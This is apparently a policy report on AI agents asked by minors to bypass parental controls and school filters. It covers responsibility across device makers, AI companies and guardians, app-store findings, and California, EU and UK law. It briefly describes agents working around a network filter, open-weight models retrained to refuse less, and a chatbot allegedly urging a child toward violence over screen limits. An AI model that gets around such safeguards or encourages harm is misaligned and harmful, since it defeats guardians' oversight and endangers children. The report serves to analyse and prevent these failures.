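A trial period lets the father agree now and still change his mind later. Without the warning about the chat, the boy might write something there that he would tell only a counsellor. If the boy doesn't feel safe raising the subject with his father, the agent should help him find another adult.

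**If a teenager asks for help removing a control and says that a parent is violent, the teenager's safety matters more than the control.** OpenAI (2025) commits to giving ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT can show local helplines.

> I'm sorry this is happening. If you're in danger now, call emergency services. A school counsellor, another adult you trust or a helpline for young people can help, and you don't have to talk to your parent first. Someone may be able to see what you do on this device, so it's safer to call from a phone you trust if you can. Which country are you in? I'll find the right number.

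Some of these choices match the views of practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study. One wanted a trusted adult or counsellor at the top of any list of resources. Another warned that young people may be put off by a word like "abuse", even if it describes their situation. The agent asks only for a country because some practitioners worried about young people revealing where they live. One also thought it would frighten a child to learn that school staff must report abuse. An agent needn't begin with that, but if she asks whether the counsellor will keep her secret, it should tell her the truth.

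Jiao and colleagues note that children sometimes say they are scared in order to get their way. The agent can give a child who says this a helpline number without testing her story, because if she made it up, the number is all she gains. It shouldn't remove the parental control, since the change could alert the parent and put her in more danger. A helpline worker can talk through that risk with her. The agent shouldn't alert the parent either.

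If a man says he is a father who has forgotten his passcode, he may be telling the truth, and a reply that assumes he is lying would insult him. The agent can take him at his word and let the company that runs the account verify his claim.

> The device maker's official account recovery can help you get back into the account that set up the controls. If a former partner set them up, the maker's support team can tell you what proof it needs. If another adult manages the device, I can help you write to them.

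This reply helps a father without giving a child who is impersonating one a way around the control. However, some honest parents will face a delay or be unable to produce the proof. The agent could help them prepare by listing the purchase records and other documents that support staff might ask for.

**An agent may run into a filter while doing a harmless task.** A 13-year-old asks an agent to collect three pictures for a presentation on volcanoes, and the network's filter blocks the site that has the third. The child hasn't asked for a bypass, so training the agent to refuse such requests might not help. An agent that keeps looking for ways to finish its task could treat the filter as a technical fault to fix.

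It should stop trying to reach that site, leave the filter alone and report the block.

> I've saved two of the three pictures. This network blocks the site with the third, so I stopped there and didn't change any settings. I can look for a similar picture on an allowed site, or help you ask whoever manages the filter to unblock the site.

Looking for another picture on a permitted site is ordinary work, but looking for another way into the blocked site would be a bypass. OpenAI's guidance on side effects fits this case better than it fits a direct request to remove a lock, because here the child didn't ask the agent to defeat the filter. The agent should also accurately report what it tried before it stopped. If the school later sees repeated attempts to reach the site, that report could keep the child from being blamed.

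## Who is responsible when a restriction is defeated?

An AI agent that declines to bypass a school's filter doesn't make the filter any stronger. If the child who asked gets through the next day with advice from a video, the AI company has done what it could, but the school still has a filter that a 13-year-old can defeat. Several parties could help prevent that, some much more easily than others.

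In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. His approach suits parental controls because it separates who could have prevented a failure from who deserves blame for it. A mother who misses a software update may deserve little blame, even if nobody else could have installed it. The approach also counts burdens on people who did nothing wrong, such as a father locked out of his own settings by a stricter lock.

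| Party | What it can do | Main cost | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and operating-system makers | Repair their controls, and tell a guardian when one goes off | Engineering, and more steps for locked-out adults | See most conversations in which someone plans a bypass |
| App stores | Check apps and their age ratings | Reviewers' time, and delays for honest developers | Control software from other sources |
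| AI companies | Stop their own agents from planning or carrying out a bypass | Turning away some adults who are entitled to help | Repair the control, or govern another company's agent |
| Developers who build on AI models | Limit what an agent can do in their product | Testing, and some lost features | Change the model's original training |
| Schools | Choose, test and correct filters on their own devices | Staff time | Set rules for a family's devices |
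| Guardians | Choose a limit, explain it and revise it | Time and arguments | Repair the software |
| Minors | Keep to a fair limit, or argue for a new one | Waiting, and sometimes losing the argument | Judge every risk as an adult would |

Guardians are the right people to choose a limit, but they are poorly placed to keep the software working. Parent Zone's tests showed that setup alone can take a long time. There are still things only guardians can do, such as keeping their password private and loosening a limit as the child grows.

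A minor who gets around a control has some responsibility, which grows with age. A nine-year-old who finds a way to play for another hour has given her parents a reason to talk to her. A 16-year-old who agreed to a limit and then secretly removed it has broken a promise, and her parents may fairly hold her to it. But she has done nothing wrong if the control was keeping her from a helpline.

### Repairing the control and restraining the agent

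Only the maker of a control can change its code. A repair can reach every family that uses the control, and it works whether the child's advice came from a friend, a video or an agent. NCOSE's *A Mainstream Contributor To Sexual Exploitation*, a page by an American campaign group that is very critical of Apple, cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal article about a flaw that let children get past Apple's web restrictions. People had reported the flaw to Apple several times over three years. Parents could have watched their children more closely in those years, but they couldn't have fixed the flaw.

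The AI company trains the agent, decides what tools it can use and can see the request, so it can stop the agent before it changes a setting. If the agent makes the change through a child's account, the device may record only that someone changed the setting.

Suppose a company's agent agrees to 20% of requests for a bypass, and its help defeats the control half the time. A child who asks once succeeds 10% of the time. The device maker could cut that to 5% by halving the control's failure rate, and the AI company could do the same by halving the share of requests its agent accepts. But if the child switches to another company's agent that always helps, the first company's refusals no longer matter, and she succeeds 50% of the time, or 25% if the device maker has repaired the control. These figures are invented, and real agents might help more readily with the weakest controls, but a repair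 lowers the child's chance of success whichever agent she uses.

The maker of a weak parental control should fix it, but the weakness doesn't excuse an agent that exploits it, just as a poor lock doesn't excuse a locksmith who opens a stranger's door. An AI company that learns of a flaw from its agent's work can also report it privately to the maker, as security researchers do.

Developers often have the easiest solution. An agent that helps with homework doesn't need to change a tablet's settings, so its developer can withhold that access. The agent then can't carry out a bypass on the tablet, even if a child persuades it to try.

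Schools have similar power over the laptops they manage, since they can decide which programs pupils may install. They are also responsible for correcting a filter that blocks too much. If a teacher can get a biology page unblocked within the hour, pupils lose one of the better reasons to look for a way round the filter.

### Controls that fail when nobody bypasses them

Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) investigated apps that use AI to sexualise photographs of people. Apple and Google both prohibit apps that undress people in photographs. The researchers created two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for a fictional 13-year-old American boy. They turned on parental controls for one Apple account and one Google account, limiting the boy to apps rated suitable for 13 and requiring a parent's account to approve downloads and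 purchases.

The researchers ran the same 14 searches on every account, then downloaded the first 15 apps that each search returned and tested them with AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. Both stores blocked four of the searches, and Apple also blocked a fifth. Across the four accounts, the researchers still found 135 apps that could produce sexualised images. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that the researchers downloaded 24 apps from Apple and 51 from Google on the accounts with parental controls.

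Both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps, so a false description can give a prohibited app a rating of 13. A parental control that relies on ratings will then let the app through. In this study, the boy did not bypass any controls, and his parent had turned on the recommended controls on two of the accounts. The stores were best placed to prevent the failure because they could test the apps before offering them to teenagers.

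It is less clear what happened at the approval step. Bot Mutiny says neither company required or suggested a parent's approval for any of these apps, although the Tech Transparency Project had set the controls to require it. Any request that did reach a parent would have been for an app with a reassuring age rating. The original study also criticises the stores for never suggesting parental controls when the researchers set up the teenager's accounts.

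Some coverage makes the findings sound more precise or more damning than they are. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the total includes apps that could add a bikini or lingerie, so not all 135 produced nudity. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that the two companies made $3.9 billion from such apps, but in the original study that was the apps' total worldwide revenue, of which a store would normally take a commission. The researchers chose searches likely to find these apps, so the results can't show how often a teenager would come across one by accident. However, both stores showed the test accounts ads for such apps.

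Apple told the researchers that it prohibits these apps and removes developers who add such features after passing review. Three days after the researchers asked for comment, Apple announced stricter rules. Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related searches. But apps the stores removed kept working on the test phones, so a parent whose child already had one would still need to find and delete it.

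Social media companies face similar criticism. The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026) describes a June report in which Snapchat let adults send message requests to children they didn't know, and Instagram prompted teenagers' accounts to connect with unknown men. The New York Times replicated many of the findings. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* (2026) includes Meta's reply that the report mostly misrepresented its features or gave no evidence that they were broken. Parents can't tell who is right from their settings page, which is a good reason for companies to publish tests of their controls.

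### Models that run outside a company's control

An AI company has much less influence over an agent once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it on their own computer and retrain it to refuse less often. The company can't withdraw those copies, see users' conversations with them or predict the users' ages.

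Refusals that the company trained into an open-weight model before release still have some value, because most children who use the model probably won't retrain it. But somebody else could retrain it not to refuse and offer the result in a convenient app. An app store could remove that app, but not copies on other websites.

Device makers have to design controls assuming that a child may have a patient and knowledgeable helper. They can't stop a model on another computer from explaining how a control works or planning a bypass, but they can make the plan less likely to work by fixing flaws quickly and requiring a guardian to approve any change to a limit. An operating system can also restrict an agent running in a child's account to what the child is allowed to do. If a control is turned off anyway, the device can tell the guardian.

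These protections have drawbacks. A lock that only a guardian can change will leave more adults with legitimate requests waiting for account recovery. A device that runs only approved programs is frustrating for a teenager who is learning to write her own. Makers can reduce both drawbacks by applying the strictest settings only to young children's accounts. Even a flawless control works only on devices where someone has set it up, so a child with an old, unrestricted laptop may not need an agent.

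### What the law covers

Most laws in this area require companies to check ages, restrict content or provide controls. Few deal with an AI system that helps a child defeat a control a guardian has chosen.

| Law | Who has duties | Does it cover an agent that helps a minor past a guardian's control? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Digital Age Assurance Act | Operating-system providers, app stores and app developers | No, but it tells developers the user's age range |
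| California's Adam's Law | Operators of companion chatbots | Partly, for controls on the chatbot itself |
| Utah and Texas app store laws | App stores and developers | No, though they deal with a child's access to apps |
| US Children's Internet Protection Act | Schools and libraries that accept certain federal discounts | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online services, including platforms open to minors | Not directly |
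| Germany's youth media treaty | Content providers, operating-system providers and app stores | No, but it requires systems to include parental controls |
| UK Online Safety Act | Pornography sites, search services and services where users share content | No specific rule |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Digital Age Assurance Act in October 2025 (California Legislature, *AB-1043 Age verification signals*, 2025), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. During account setup, the operating system must prompt an adult to enter the age or birth date of the device's user. It then sends apps one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

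Newsom signed amendments in September 2026. LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026) gives the text as passed, which forbids anyone to request the signal unless a law requires it. The amended Act also excludes people who distribute operating systems that others may copy, share and modify, so a computer with such a system might not send a signal. The exclusion doesn't mention AI models, so a developer who offers an app built on an open-weight model through an app store would apparently still have to request the user's age range.

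The Act's main effect on bypass requests is to make it harder for developers to claim they didn't know a user's age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the Act treats a developer who receives the age signal as knowing the user's age range. An agent's developer that has received an "under 13" signal therefore can't easily defend a bypass by saying it took the child for an adult. The Act doesn't restrict what an agent may say or do.

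Adam's Law, a California chatbot law that Newsom also signed in September 2026, comes closest to this report's subject. Operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from "encouraging or instructing a child user to circumvent parental controls or conceal usage", according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

The ban on helping children bypass parental controls is narrower than it sounds, because the law defines a parental control as a feature that helps a parent support a child's use of a *companion chatbot*. The ban would clearly cover a chatbot that taught a 14-year-old to get round her daily limit on that chatbot, but probably not one that taught her to get past a school filter or a tablet's bedtime lock. A time limit that her parents set for the chatbot through the tablet is harder to classify, because the definition doesn't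 say which company must supply the feature.

The wording also fits chatbots better than agents. An agent that changed the setting itself, without telling the child how, would not obviously be "encouraging or instructing" her. A court might read the phrase more broadly, but the law doesn't clearly cover this kind of help, which is the most serious.

The law applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that respond like a human, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. Eichen and Leong think this will include some general-purpose chatbots. It might not include an agent that only writes code or operates a browser, even though such an agent could do more to a family's device than a chatbot could.

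The law allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances. A chatbot could therefore decline to remove a limit and still help a frightened teenager find a counsellor. In a suicide or self-harm emergency, an operator may notify a linked parent, but not if the notice itself risks serious harm to the child. If it does notify the parent, it must tell the child that it is doing so.

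Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A family can also sue, but only if the child suffered actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress and financial harm must exceed $1,000, so losing a few hours of sleep would probably not be enough.

None of this was in force in December 2026. The age-assurance rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and the rule on circumvention on 1 July. The new law also repeals California's earlier protections for users an operator knows are minors, such as break reminders every three hours. Judging by the law's dates, those protections seem to end six months before their replacements begin.

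Utah passed a law in March 2025 that requires app stores to verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Texas passed a similar law two months later. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, ruling that it probably violated the right to free speech. The state appealed. Laws like these could let a parent stop a child from downloading an agent, but they don't govern how the agent behaves afterwards. A parent's consent may also be poorly informed if the developer has given the app a false age rating.

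The Children's Internet Protection Act puts its conditions on schools, which must have an internet safety policy as well as a filter. If an agent helps a pupil get past the filter, the Act gives the school no claim against the AI company.

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's guidelines encourage effective age checks for high-risk services such as pornography and gambling but, according to Lueks and colleagues, don't make them an outright legal duty. A private conversation with an agent doesn't easily fit the Act's definition of a platform, which is a service that spreads its users' content to the public.

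The guidelines could still affect agents indirectly. An age check that minors can easily bypass counts as ineffective under them, and companies have to consider what minors of the relevant age can do. A check that a 13-year-old could not get past alone might fail that test if agents routinely help 13-year-olds get past it. Lueks and colleagues report that a recent German reform goes further on the controls themselves, requiring operating systems and app stores to build them in.

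The UK's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use highly effective age checks. Search services and content-sharing services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to children and protect them from harmful material. These duties can apply to some AI products, depending on how they work, but they concern content, not a guardian's settings. In January 2026 the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, voted for a proposal to stop companies from supplying VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, to under-18s. The proposal would restrict one kind of tool but would not address an AI agent that suggests or carries out another kind of bypass.

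Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

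These allegations are about safety in general, and the reported claims don't include helping children get past a parent's controls. But the legal theory could matter to parents, because a company might be liable for misleading them if it advertises a control as protecting children and the control fails to do so.

*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) cites an NPR report on an earlier lawsuit, which alleged that a chatbot had hinted a child should kill his parents over screen-time limits. Adam's Law would require operators to take reasonable measures against such a reply because it encourages violence, whether or not the limit counted as a parental control.

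### Are companies being asked to act as parents?

Critics of these laws argue that legislators are handing companies decisions that belong to families. Adam's Law gives that argument some support. Unless a parent changes the defaults, a child may use a chatbot for no more than one hour per session and two hours a day. The operator must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers' memory settings. If no parent's account is linked, nobody can change these defaults. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account therefore gets the state's limits, even if her parents would allow her another hour to revise for an exam.

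The usual reply is that most families never set up controls, so somebody has to choose the defaults. Torney told a Senate subcommittee that seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew. Parents can hardly limit chatbot use they don't know about. Torney works for Common Sense Media, which campaigns for stricter rules, and his figures come from 2024, so more parents may know now.

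The British privacy regulator's survey and the one that Lueks and colleagues cite suggest that most families use some parental controls but not all of them. This supports sensible defaults that a parent can change in a few minutes more than it supports limits that stay fixed until a parent links an account.

Businesses object mainly to the cost. CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called an early version of Adam's Law a step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* records the American Innovators Network's complaint that the bill's costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032, but they must follow its other rules.

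Civil liberties groups worry instead that protecting children means checking everyone. Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *A.B. 1043’s Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone*, argues that a safer internet doesn't require people to give up privacy or free speech. Her colleague Alajaji (2026), in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, welcomed the removal of language that she thought would have threatened people's privacy and speech when they were merely browsing the web.

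California's device age signal is less intrusive than a document check because an adult enters the age and apps receive only an age range. But Eichen and Leong note that the signal may be missing when someone opens a chatbot in a browser. Operators would then have to follow rules that California's attorney general proposed in May 2026, which do not accept a user's own statement of age but allow methods such as face analysis or government ID.

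Adam's Law lets an operator avoid age checks by treating every user as a child. An adult then could not lift the two-hour daily limit until the operator knew they were an adult. Few companies are likely to accept that for all their customers, so most will probably check ages. The civil liberties objection is therefore strong against rules that give adults and children different products.

This argument is much weaker against a rule that agents must not plan or carry out a bypass of a guardian's control. An agent can follow that rule without knowing anyone's age, because the same reply suits every user. The guardian also still chooses the limit, which answers much of the complaint about companies acting as parents.

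California could move towards such a rule by extending the circumvention clause in Adam's Law to controls on devices and accounts, and to agents that make the change themselves. The extended clause would need to keep the exception for information about abuse. Otherwise an operator worried about penalties might train its agent to refuse a frightened child who asks how to reach a helpline that her father has blocked.
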